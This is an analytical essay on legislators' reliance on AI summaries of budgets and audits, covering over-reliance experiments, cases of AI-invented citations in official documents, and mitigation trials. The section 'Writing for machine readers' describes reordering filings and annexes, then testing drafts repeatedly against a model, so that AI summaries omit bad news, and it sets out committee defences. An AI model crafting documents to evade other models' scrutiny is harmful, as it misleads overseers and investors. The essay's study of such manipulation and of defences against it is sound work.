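Some evidence suggests that people who learn from AI summaries end up thinking more alike. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about subjects such as gardening and health from either a chatbot or an ordinary web search. The chatbot users then gave advice that was more similar and contained fewer concrete facts. Giving gardening advice is very different from questioning a budget, but committee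 members who all consult the same chatbot could plausibly end up asking more similar questions.

### The case for giving members AI summaries

Reliance on AI summaries should also be compared with how members cope now. Nick Clark (2025), in *Smart Support for Councillors*, argues that AI could make elected members less dependent on officials. He wrote it for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank supported by business chief executives.

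Councillors in a large New Zealand city may receive 500 to 1,000 pages for each round of meetings, often with only two or three days to read them. At two minutes a page, 750 pages would take 25 hours. Many councillors have other jobs, and few have any research staff. Officials write the reports and choose which options to present, and councillors who run out of time often accept their recommendations. Without an AI summary, these councillors would often rely on the executive summary, which the same officials wrote.

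Giving every councillor a researcher would solve the problem, but Clark thinks most councils could not afford it. He imagines a councillor using an AI assistant on a real 68-page report from December 2024 on Wellington's transport plan. The councillor asks for an overview and then for the plan's risks and flaws. The assistant lists ten, including the lack of detailed cost estimates and of binding milestones. It then suggests questions for the meeting and describes how an economist might view the plan.

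Asking an AI tool for a document's flaws is more useful for scrutiny than asking only for a summary, because a summary condenses what officials chose to write, while a list of flaws can include things they left out, such as the cost. Members could also ask for the flaws in a budget, to reduce omission errors.

Clark's councillor is imaginary, so the example shows what a tool can produce but not whether it improves scrutiny. A chatbot asked for flaws will probably find some in any plan, even a sound one. A councillor who has ten criticisms but time for only two questions still has to know which criticisms matter.

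Nick Clark also warns that AI tools may favour material the council produced, which would defeat their purpose. He recommends training and pilot schemes because councillors who depend on AI before they understand the basics may never learn to judge a proposal for themselves. His case is more persuasive for a small council than for a national legislature with its own budget office, where a summary might replace independent analysis.

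### What AI summaries did to investors' questions

Financial markets have a similar imbalance. The University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* explains that large institutions have teams to interpret complex company documents, while small investors read them with far fewer resources.

*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (Wong, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested in a field experiment whether investors ask more questions when given an AI summary of a company's annual report during its virtual conference call. Companies with summaries received 46% more questions than those in the control group.

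The questions were also closer to the topics in the summaries and more likely to come from less experienced investors. Managers at these companies gave investors longer and more detailed answers, according to the 2025 version of *Enhancing Investor Engagement*.

The experiment is good evidence for Clark's side of the argument because it measured what people did on real calls, and the people it helped most resemble new committee members. The managers' longer answers suggest that they took the questions seriously, although they may also have been happy to talk about the subjects in the summaries.

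The effect on other subjects is less clear, because a summary can increase the total number of questions while reducing the number about topics it leaves out. Suppose investors would normally ask ten questions, five of them about topics outside the summary. A 46% increase brings the total to 14.6. If less than about 34% of these (5 ÷ 14.6) are about topics outside the summary, investors ask fewer such questions than before. At 25%, for example, they ask about 3.7.

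Topics that a summary leaves out are more likely to be neglected in a legislature, because a hearing has a fixed length. If the committee has time for only ten questions, every extra question about the summary's topics displaces one about something else. Written questions avoid this limit where members may submit as many as they like.

#### Reading and remembering

Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp studied what happened when The Wall Street Journal began adding AI summaries to some articles. Their sample has 1,734 articles about 158 companies, and about a third of the articles include a summary, according to LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*.

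Singapore Management University's *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Media* reports that articles with AI summaries led to more trading and larger price movements. The extra trading was associated with information in the summary, not with the rest of the article. This looks like the steering that Wong and colleagues found, but a good summary selects the most important information, and investors might have reacted more strongly to that information anyway.

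Cho and colleagues also ran an experiment in which graduate business students read news articles with or without an AI summary. Those who had a summary remembered more of the full article and felt more confident. Ethier (2026) points out in *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI's Biggest Assumptions* that this challenges the fear that summaries encourage people to skim. Investors also searched for more information after the Journal published articles with summaries.

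These results seem to conflict with the seven experiments that Digital Watch describes, in which people who used AI digests remembered less. The results most likely differ because Cho's students had the article as well as the summary, whereas the chatbot users relied on digests instead of other sources. A summary may help people follow a text that they then read, but few members will go on to read a thousand-page budget.

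#### Confidence after using a chatbot

It may also matter whether members read a prepared summary or question a chatbot. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, gave 264 accounting students the financial results of two invented companies and asked them five questions about each. One group worked without AI, another had a page of ready-made AI answers, and a third could get the same information by questioning a chatbot.

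Afterwards the students took a quiz on the two companies and rated how well they could answer questions about another company's annual report without help.

| Help available | Quiz score out of 10 | Self-rated ability, from 1 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.62 | 6.11 |
| Ready-made AI answers | 6.65 | 6.22 |
| Chatbot | 6.05 | 6.69 |

Both kinds of AI help clearly improved the quiz scores. The chatbot users learned less than the students with ready-made answers but thought more highly of their own ability. Croom suggests that an interactive tool makes it harder for users to distinguish their own abilities from the tool's, so they take credit for some of its work.

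The evidence for inflated confidence is fairly weak. The gap between the two AI groups was about half a point on an 11-point scale, and it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. A second experiment, with 120 students, found a similar gap that narrowly missed significance even in a one-sided test.

In the third, with 389 people with investing experience, the chatbot slightly raised self-ratings after complex questions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. After simple questions, the chatbot group's ratings were lower. The overall pattern still fits Croom's explanation, since people who could have done the task themselves have less of the tool's work to take credit for.

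Croom designed the AI's answers to be accurate, so the experiments do not show what happens when a tool is wrong. They do suggest that a parliament should consider giving members a prepared briefing before it buys them chatbot licences. However, Croom's ready-made answers covered exactly what the quiz asked about, and a parliamentary briefing may leave out something a member needs.

If members do overestimate their own ability, they may be less inclined to ask the budget office for help, though Croom did not test this. In his third experiment, he asked people how willing they were to invest. He expected the chatbot to affect their willingness more after complex questions than after simple ones, but the direct comparison did not show this. A further analysis suggested that after complex questions the chatbot made people more confident about evaluating the company, and that this confidence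 made them more willing to invest.

### Writing for machine readers

Once investors use AI to read company documents, companies have a reason to write for the AI. Some already draft their filings so that models are more likely to miss or play down bad news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). The article does not name these companies, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but it includes a good demonstration that the method can work.

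Bradford Levy, a researcher at the University of Chicago, has students try to get a more favourable AI reading of a company's filing by reordering its paragraphs and sections without rewriting them. Other students then try to undo the bias. Reordering can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document, as Cunningham and colleagues also found with debates.

Writing for AI readers can also be legitimate. Design Portfolio, the agency that published *Why digital summary reports are becoming a strategic necessity*, sells companies online versions of their annual reports, designed for both people and AI. Clear headings help any reader, though each company still chooses what to put at the front of its report.

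A finance ministry could use the same methods on a budget. It usually decides the order of the annexes, so it could put the airline guarantee in the middle of a long one under a dull heading. There appears to be no documented case of a government doing this to influence AI summaries. Intent would be hard to prove, since the ministry could say it was following last year's layout.

Ministers have always been able to hide bad news in an annex, but they had to guess what people would overlook. If parliament uses a commercial model, the ministry can run a draft budget through the same model before publishing it. Officials could then rearrange the document until an unwelcome item, such as a guarantee, no longer appears in the summary. The model's summaries vary from one run to the next, so this would not always work, but the ministry can test the draft as often as it likes.

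A committee can make this harder by having the tool summarise each annex separately. It can also reorder the sections, as Levy's students do, have the tool summarise them again, and look for items that appear in only some of the summaries. A more reliable defence is to require the government to list all its guarantees in one standard table, which members can check without AI.

AI makes some kinds of concealment harder. A Bloomberg Government article quotes Wesley Gray, the head of an investment firm, who thinks companies can no longer hide information deep in a filing because "now everyone has a supercomputer". Investors can use AI to find changes in a company's accounting policies over several years, with references to the original documents. A public accounts committee could compare audit reports in the same way and discover, for example, that the auditor had requested the same payroll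 checks four times, but only if someone thought to make the comparison.

Officials might also behave differently in hearings if they expect members to use AI. *Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors*, a registered experiment on Chinese companies' online meetings with investors in 2025, examines whether managers respond differently to investors who seem to have AI and whether the tone of the companies' later mandatory reports changes. Its results do not appear to be public yet, and no similar trial with ministers seems to exist.

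### When the government uses AI too

Legislators may also be summarising text that the government wrote with AI. In May 2025 California announced that its Department of Finance, part of the executive branch, would use AI to help analyse what bills would cost. The department's staff review more than 1,000 bills and proposals a year, according to the California Department of Technology's *California will use GenAI to accelerate legislative bill analysis* (2025). A tool from the company Authorium was meant to help them summarise bills, collect financial information from state agencies and search for background. No evaluation of the tool's accuracy appears to be public.

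A legislator who asks a chatbot to summarise one of these analyses could be reading an AI summary of partly AI-written text. Suppose an agency warns that a bill's cost could double if more people than expected apply for a benefit. If the department's analyses include 80% of such warnings, and the chatbot keeps 80% of those, only 64% reach the legislator (0.8 × 0.8). The department's staff may well catch some omissions, which would raise the figure.

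The usual advice to check the original is less effective here. A legislator who checks the chatbot's summary against the department's analysis may find that the two match, because the warning was already missing from the analysis. The legislator would have to go back to the agency's own estimate to find it. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the California legislature's own fiscal adviser, can provide a useful second opinion if it works from the agencies' figures rather than the department's analysis.

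Finance ministries have generally been cautious about having AI write their fiscal reports, according to the OECD's *AI in public financial management*. The OECD suggests they may be worried about accuracy, who would be responsible for mistakes, and what the change would mean for auditors and lawmakers.

Some ministries already use AI to produce or check the underlying figures. Brazil's treasury uses it to sort the spending of state and local governments into categories such as health and education. This used to take 1,000 hours of staff time and now takes eight, with an accuracy of more than 97%. The remaining errors could carry over into any summary of the figures, and a legislator would have no way to see them. But people also made mistakes sorting the spending by hand, so the AI figures may still be an improvement.

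AI can also help governments notice problems. In 2022 France's public finance directorate tested an AI system for identifying municipalities in financial difficulty. The system flagged about 1,000 of the 2,500 municipalities in the test, including about 170 (17%) that an older algorithm had missed. The OECD does not report how many of the 170 were in difficulty, so some may have been false alarms.

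AI economic forecasts can be more accurate than traditional ones, but they raise a different problem for legislators because people cannot fully follow how the best AI models produce them. The OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025) describes this as progress in accuracy but a step back in fiscal transparency. In the earlier deficit example, a member could ask the finance minister why the government expects revenue to grow by 3% when the budget office expects 2%. The minister may have no useful answer if the 3% comes from a model that officials cannot explain.

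Governments mostly use AI to support human forecasters. Sweden's financial management authority has built a forecasting tool that shows how much each variable contributes to a forecast. A committee with access to such a tool could see, for example, that a forecast depends heavily on exports, and ask what happens if exports fall.

There is much less evidence about auditors. According to the OECD, supreme audit institutions and independent fiscal bodies are only beginning to develop the methods and skills they need to oversee fiscal processes that use AI. That finding is about how they examine the government's AI, and is little guide to whether they use AI to write or summarise their own reports.

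If auditors use AI to help write their reports, a public accounts committee that summarises those reports with a chatbot faces the same problem as a California legislator, with fewer ways to detect it. The committee can check a ministry's figures against an audit report, but it usually has no second audit to check the first one against. It would have to ask the auditors which parts of the report AI helped to write and how they checked those parts against the evidence.

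## Documented cases of AI errors reaching public decision-makers

Public decision-makers in several countries have received documents containing errors that AI probably introduced. Most of the known errors are invented sources. In each case, the person who used the AI may have failed to check its output, the recipient may have trusted the document too much, or both may have happened.

### School closures in Tromsø

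In March 2025 the newspaper iTromsø reported that a municipal report on closing schools in Tromsø, a city in northern Norway, cited sources that did not exist. The city's administration had prepared the report to support its plans for the schools. Some of the invented studies carried the names of real education researchers. The municipality admitted that it had used AI and halted the process before councillors voted.

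The councillors never had to make a decision based on the report, so the case does not show whether they would have noticed the problem themselves. School closures also attract determined opponents, so an error in the argument for one is more likely to be found than an error in, say, an annex on loan guarantees.

### Deloitte's report to an Australian department

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte on 23 December 2024 to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, according to a letter from the Department of Finance. The framework includes an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025.

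Chris Rudge, an academic who studies welfare law, found up to 20 errors in the Deloitte report, according to Newser's *Australia Paid Deloitte $290K for a Report. There's an AI Issue*. The first he noticed was a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public law at Sydney University. Rudge had never heard of the book and concluded that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best-kept secret".

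A footnote to Deloitte's statement of assurance, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, cites what appears to be the same invented book. The footnote supports a line saying that the reviewers had consulted academic literature.

DEWR heard about the errors from a journalist, who passed on an academic's concerns. A DEWR deputy secretary told Deloitte that the allegations were serious and asked for an answer by the end of the day. On 27 August the journalist sent further questions, this time about court cases cited in the report, according to emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI*.

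A corrected version followed, dated 26 September. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". They included removing quotes attributed to a federal court judge, which is more serious than correcting a footnote. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 with further corrections, about five months after the questions about court cases.

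In the September version, Deloitte also disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through a system that DEWR licensed and hosted. A DEWR spokesperson told Accounting Times that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be right, since Deloitte also interviewed staff and examined the IT system. But a reader of the July version would have had to check every source to know which conclusions depended on invented ones.

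Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, about 22%, according to an Australian Greens press release on evidence given to the Senate (*Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025). In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Senators pursued the matter at estimates hearings, where they question officials about government spending. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the Deloitte review and other consultants' use of AI among the topics on 9 October. This scrutiny was useful, but it began only after an academic and a journalist had found the errors, and even the Department of Finance had learned of them from the media.

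### Invented research in evidence to Australian inquiries

A parliamentary inquiry collects written evidence, called submissions, from experts, companies, campaigners and the public. The committee publishes the submissions and draws on them in its report. In September 2026 the Guardian found at least 39 submissions that misdescribed real research or cited research that does not exist, according to Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026). An academic at the Australian National University warned that members could base decisions on evidence that doesn't exist.

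Some committee reports had already cited submissions whose sources mostly appear to be invented, according to AInauten's *'Scary': how misinformation and AI hallucinations are infiltrating Australia's parliament*, a brief summary of the Guardian's findings. Of all these cases, this is the most direct evidence that such errors have got past legislators and their staff. How serious it is depends on how the committees used the submissions. Repeating an invented finding as fact would be much worse than citing a submission only to record that a group opposes a policy, which is accurate even if the group's sources are invented.

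One such submission, to a Senate inquiry into misinformation about climate change and energy, cited nonexistent wind farms and articles, according to *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026). The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* to the inquiry's report lists the submission under the name of the group Rainforest Reserves Australia, along with replies from the Australian Conservation Foundation and Robert Brulle, an academic whose work the submission had misrepresented.

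Brulle's reply arrived on 28 October 2025, almost five months before the committee's report was due, so the committee had time to consider it. The reply depended on Brulle finding out about the submission and choosing to respond. An invented article has no author who could respond in this way, unless the AI has attributed it to real people.

Checking every submission would take far more work. The inquiry accepted 243, according to *Chapter 1* of the Parliament of Australia's report. If checking the references in each took an hour, one staff member would need about six weeks to check them all.

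### AI-drafted bills in the US House

Non-partisan lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bills. On 17 August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office error-filled drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT. Politico had interviewed eight current and former officials, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026).

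Moon (2026), in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, reports wrong terms and incorrect citations in AI-generated bills. NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals* also reports misquoted laws and flawed definitions, which could lead to lawsuits if they became law.

Some of these errors would also change what a bill costs. Wade Ballou, who led the House Office of the Legislative Counsel from 2016 to 2024, gave the example of whether money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant", as TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) recounts. For a family that pays tax at 22% on its last dollars of income, a $1,000 childcare credit would save up to $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction would save $220.

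| Wording in the bill | What the family gains | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | $1,000 | Reduces the tax bill itself, if the family owes at least that much |
| Tax deduction | $220 | Reduces the income on which the family pays tax |
| Tax exclusion | $220 | Leaves $1,000 the family has received out of its taxable income |
| Grant | $1,000, if untaxed | Pays the family directly, even if it owes no tax |

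A member who read only a summary, such as "gives families $1,000 of childcare relief", might not notice which of the four the draft contained. The office's lawyers are responsible for catching such errors, and they did in the reported cases. No law appears to have passed with one of these errors.

An anonymous source who had advised the office on technology told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would writing the bills from scratch. This is one person's judgement, and nobody has published a count of the AI drafts or measured the time they take.

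The office already had a heavy workload. Its head, Warren Burke, said in testimony quoted by Stan that it prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the two years of the previous Congress. That is about 330 documents a year for each of the 78 lawyers it had in 2025, more than half of whom have less than ten years' service.

Gizmodo reports that requests for legislation rose by 72% between 2023 and 2025. Both were the first year of a new Congress, so the comparison is fair, but AI may account for only part of the increase. TaxProf Blog points out that congressional staff were getting details wrong long before AI, and traces the problem to decades of lost expertise. In the past, members of the tax committee discussed what a bill should do, and the specialist drafting it then questioned staff about the policy choices before writing any legal text. A chatbot can produce the text before anyone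 has made those choices.

### The closest cases to a budget figure or an audit finding

No reported case appears to have turned on a wrong budget figure or a misread audit finding. Two Australian cases come fairly close.

One documented case concerns a request for A$20 million of public money for gambling education. Briefly's *AI reference errors cloud gambling education funding bid* reports that The Guardian found at least 21 faulty references in the evidence review behind the request. A senator complained that the review was "full of AI hallucinations". The 21 include broken links and links to the wrong paper as well as papers that seem not to exist, so the number of invented sources is smaller. The faults were in the evidence that the programme would work, not in its cost, but they could still mislead a committee deciding whether to fund it.

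In the other case, a group of accounting academics included case studies invented by Google's Bard chatbot in a 2023 submission to an inquiry into consulting firms. The submission linked KPMG to a wage scandal at the 7-Eleven chain and accused Deloitte of helping a bank to defraud its customers, according to *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI*. Both claims were false, and both firms objected. Parliamentary privilege, which covers evidence to parliament, protected the claims from defamation suits.

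A submission to parliament by a group of academics had to be withdrawn after it was published with AI-drafted inaccuracies. The academics admitted that the errors concerned private firms' "audit activities and involvement in financial scandals", Information Age reports. Senator Richard Colbeck, apparently referring to this case, raised the limited capacity of committee staff to check submissions, according to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*. The case differs from the work of a public accounts committee, which examines an official auditor's report on the government.

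### Careless authors and trusting readers

An invented source in a document shows that whoever prepared it didn't check its sources properly. They may have believed the AI, which would be automation bias, or they may have had doubts but been too rushed or indifferent to act on them. Many congressional staff told reporters they know chatbots occasionally invent bills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so ignorance of the problem can't explain every failure to check.

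An invented source is weaker evidence of automation bias in the reader than in the writer, because the reader may not know that anyone used AI. A senator who accepts a charity's submission, or a department that accepts a consultant's report, is trusting whoever supplied it. Their mistakes can do as much damage as those of people who trust a chatbot too much, but warning them about chatbots will not help unless they know which documents to suspect.

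The clearest case of a reader trusting a document too much comes from the parole board in Tasmania, Australia. In December 2024 and May 2025, the board restricted what Susan Neill-Fraser, who was on parole, could say in public about her claim of innocence. It relied partly on a document from its secretary that cited earlier legal decisions, according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026). The decisions did not exist, and AI had probably invented them.

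The state conceded the point after the Human Rights Law Centre challenged the restrictions, and in September 2026 the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared them invalid. The board had acted on the document, although looking up the cited decisions would have exposed the problem. Its members were in a similar position to a committee briefed by its own staff. They may have assumed that the secretary had checked the cases, and if so, their mistake was trusting a colleague rather than a machine.

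| Case | Who caught the error | At what stage | Who had already relied on the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø schools | A local newspaper | Before the council voted | The administration, in its proposals |
| Deloitte report | An academic, followed up by a journalist | After delivery | The department, which began work on urgent recommendations |
| Submissions to Australian inquiries | The Guardian, in its 2026 analysis | After some committees had reported | Committees that cited them |
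| US House drafts | The House's own lawyers | During drafting | The offices and groups that sent them |
| Tasmanian parole conditions | The error emerged in a court challenge | After the restrictions took effect | The parole board |

The House was the only institution whose ordinary checking caught the errors. Its lawyers were doing familiar work, as were the experts who showed less automation bias in experiments. They also had to work through the wording to produce a bill, whereas a committee can cite a submission without opening its references. The offices that sent the drafts may not have trusted them too much, since giving a specialist a rough AI draft is reasonable if the sender says it is rough.

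### Counting over-reliance in the AI Incident Database

A broader count comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. For *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, researchers gave two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model the same instructions and had each read the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents.

The instructions defined over-reliance broadly, to include both following AI advice without checking it and leaving a decision that needed human judgement entirely to AI. An AI error alone did not count. The researchers labelled an incident as over-reliance only if all three models classified it that way, which was the case for 147 incidents (11%).

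To check the labels, one of the researchers judged 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers. The labels matched in 78 cases. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for matches expected by chance, was 0.53, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The published account of this check has an inconsistency. The researchers describe choosing 50 incidents that the models had labelled as over-reliance and 50 that they had not, but the reported results fit a split of 37 and 63. On those figures, the researcher agreed with 26 of the 37 positive labels and found over-reliance in 11 of the other 63 incidents. If the whole database followed the same pattern, the number of over-reliance incidents would be about

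147 × 26/37 + 1,192 × 11/63 ≈ 103 + 208 = 311.

This is more than double the published count, which suggests that requiring all three models to agree may have missed many cases. The estimate is rough because it depends on one person's judgement of a small sample. The researchers recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

The 11% is a share of reported incidents involving all kinds of AI from 2015 to 2025, in hospitals and courts as well as in government. Even a perfect count would not measure how often people over-rely on AI, because nobody knows how many times people used AI in that period without an incident, or with one that nobody reported.

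### Why the known cases are mostly invented sources

A reader can often expose an invented source by searching a library catalogue or asking its supposed author. Omissions are harder to prove, as they were in the tests of summaries, and they go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

Suppose a parliament receives 100 faulty AI summaries, of which 20 contain an invented source and 80 omit something important. If outsiders discover half of the invented sources but only one in 40 of the omissions, the public hears about ten invented sources and two omissions. Invented sources then make up 20% of the faults but 83% of the known cases. These numbers are hypothetical, but the public record will overrepresent invented sources whenever people discover them much more easily than omissions.

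Collections of cases have the same distortion. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, gathers five cases in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or semi-official documents. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which draws on press coverage, has an entry for the House drafts titled *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers*. An AI-written note in the entry classifies them as an incident that had "directly led to harm", partly because lawsuits might follow. If the lawyers had corrected the drafts and never spoken to Politico, the monitor would probably have no entry for them.

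The cases may also overstate AI's role, because people made citation errors long before chatbots. A report on age checks for Australia's teenage social media ban contained faulty references, and its writers admitted using ChatGPT for editing but denied that it had invented the references, according to AInauten's *Report supporting Australia's teen social media ban appears to contain AI hallucinations*. Some of the 39 submissions that the Guardian identified could likewise contain ordinary human mistakes.

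Because of these problems, even a long list of cases could not give an error rate. A parliament that wanted one could take a random sample of the AI summaries its members had used, have specialists compare each with the original, and then ask the members which errors they had noticed. It could start with summaries of a budget that has already passed, so the specialists would have time to read the annexes.

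## Trials of measures meant to reduce over-reliance

Researchers have tried several ways to help people catch more AI errors, such as making them answer before they see the AI's answer, adding explanations or source links, issuing warnings, paying for accuracy and training users. Nobody appears to have tested any of these on legislators. Most participants have been doctors or people recruited online.

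The most useful trials record how people respond to good advice as well as bad, because a warning that made members ignore every summary would also deprive them of accurate information.

### Recording one's own view first

People who see the AI's answer first tend to start from it. If they have already written down a different answer, they have a disagreement to resolve and may look more closely at the evidence. Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses for a similar purpose.

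Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this kind of cognitive forcing on AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people in the United States and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate and what could replace it. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so the suggestion was wrong. A budget summary can mislead in the same way by leaving out an item that is in the source.

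In one version of the task, participants worked without AI. In others, they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the three forcing versions, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to replace.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
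| Suggestion shown straight away | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing versions | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, although people did much better on those meals without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing seems to have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% in those cases. If so, forcing raises average accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

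That threshold is rough, because the overall difference was small enough to be due to chance. Average accuracy may also be the wrong standard for a committee, because missing a 500 million guarantee does more harm than doubting a few correct lines.

The three forcing versions performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer works better than a 30-second wait. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit also varied between participants. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the complete task right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For other participants the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. If a parliament made such a procedure optional, the members who most needed it might not use it.

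Later work is less encouraging. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models, cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grew tired of alerts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption increases mental effort and can reduce performance.

Recording a view first is also harder with a budget than with a plate of food, because members can't form a view of a thousand-page document before reading it. Before opening the summary, they could instead write down questions they want answered, such as whether any agency has taken on new work or whether the government has guaranteed anyone's debts. They could then look in the budget for any answers the summary doesn't give. This would take a few minutes, but nobody seems to have tested it.

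### Explanations and source links

Explanations are meant to help people notice when the AI's reasoning is faulty, but in some studies they increased over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In their own experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion straight away, with an explanation, chose the right ingredient for only 8% of the meals where the AI was wrong.

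*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a similar result with doctors, who saw a model's answer and then its step-by-step reasoning. When the answer was biased, the doctors' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The evidence is weak because the estimates are very imprecise and a doctor whose answer stayed the same may have ignored the bad advice.

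Explanations should be more useful when they make an answer easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. "Funding rises 5% because flood protection is a priority" gives a member nothing to check, whereas a member who reads "Funding rises by 20 million, but the agency takes over work that costs 30 million" can look up both figures in the budget and do the subtraction.

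Source links are meant to make checking easier. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares doctors' answers to the same medical questions before and after they saw a model's answer with its sources. The doctors rated whether each source supported the model's answer.

| | No source rated as supporting the answer | At least one source rated as supporting it |
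|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and adopted the AI's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and resisted the AI's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Doctors were more inclined to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, when they rated its citations as supporting it. The citations may not have caused all of this, because doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to rate its source as supporting it. But some effect is plausible, since *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists citations among the features that make a model's text seem authoritative.

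A link can also be correct and still mislead. If the link beside "Funding rises 5%" leads to a table showing 400 million and 420 million, a member who follows it will find the statement is true, but the transfer of flood forecasting is in a different table. Links are worth having because they take seconds to follow and can expose wrong figures and invented sources, but they give little protection against missing context.

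### Checking an AI that is usually right

One might expect more thorough research to work better than following a link. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right.

In the first trial, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded their own answer, questioned a chatbot and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's initial answer was right for three of the four.

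Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but it would have reached 75% if they had accepted all of the chatbot's initial answers. They still deferred to the chatbot after recording their own view first, and the average probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81%. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had no strong reason to defend their first answer. The same may be true of a legislator who knows nothing about defence procurement.

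Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before they questioned the chatbot. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did clearly better than the others on questions where the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. A committee researcher could copy the method with very little effort by asking a chatbot for the strongest argument that the environment agency gains from the budget and the strongest argument that it loses.

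Contradictions helped some participants too. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer after the chatbot first gave a wrong one. In 40 of them, the participant got the chatbot to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. In another 20, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. Questioning a summary closely may therefore expose an unstable claim, but it is less likely to expose a guarantee that the tool never retrieved, because the tool would have nothing to contradict.

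The second study gave people more time and the freedom to search the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions. GPT-4 had answered 75% of them correctly. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question, and half also received a list of AI-written research questions meant to help them test the answer.

| | Participants | Average accuracy |
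|---|---|---|
| AI answer and own research | Control group | 74% |
| AI answer, research questions and own research | Group with the list | 73% |
| Own research without AI | 10 | 73% |

None of this research made people more accurate than the AI alone, but it did make them more confident in the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong and even when they earned $15 for each correct judgement. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if it was irrelevant to the conclusion.

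The same could happen with a budget summary. A researcher who confirms the agency's name, last year's total and this year's total might become more confident that the agency is "one of this year's winners", even though none of those checks tests that claim. Looking for evidence that the agency has lost money would be a better test.

The AI-written research questions probably failed because many were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert. A committee would be wise to have its own specialists write any checklist, since a model that omits an item from the summary may also omit it from the checklist.

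Scores also varied widely from person to person. Of the ten people who worked without AI, two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working without AI is better, but a parliament may gain more from choosing the right person to check the work than from giving everyone the same checking tool.

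### Warnings and uncertainty statements

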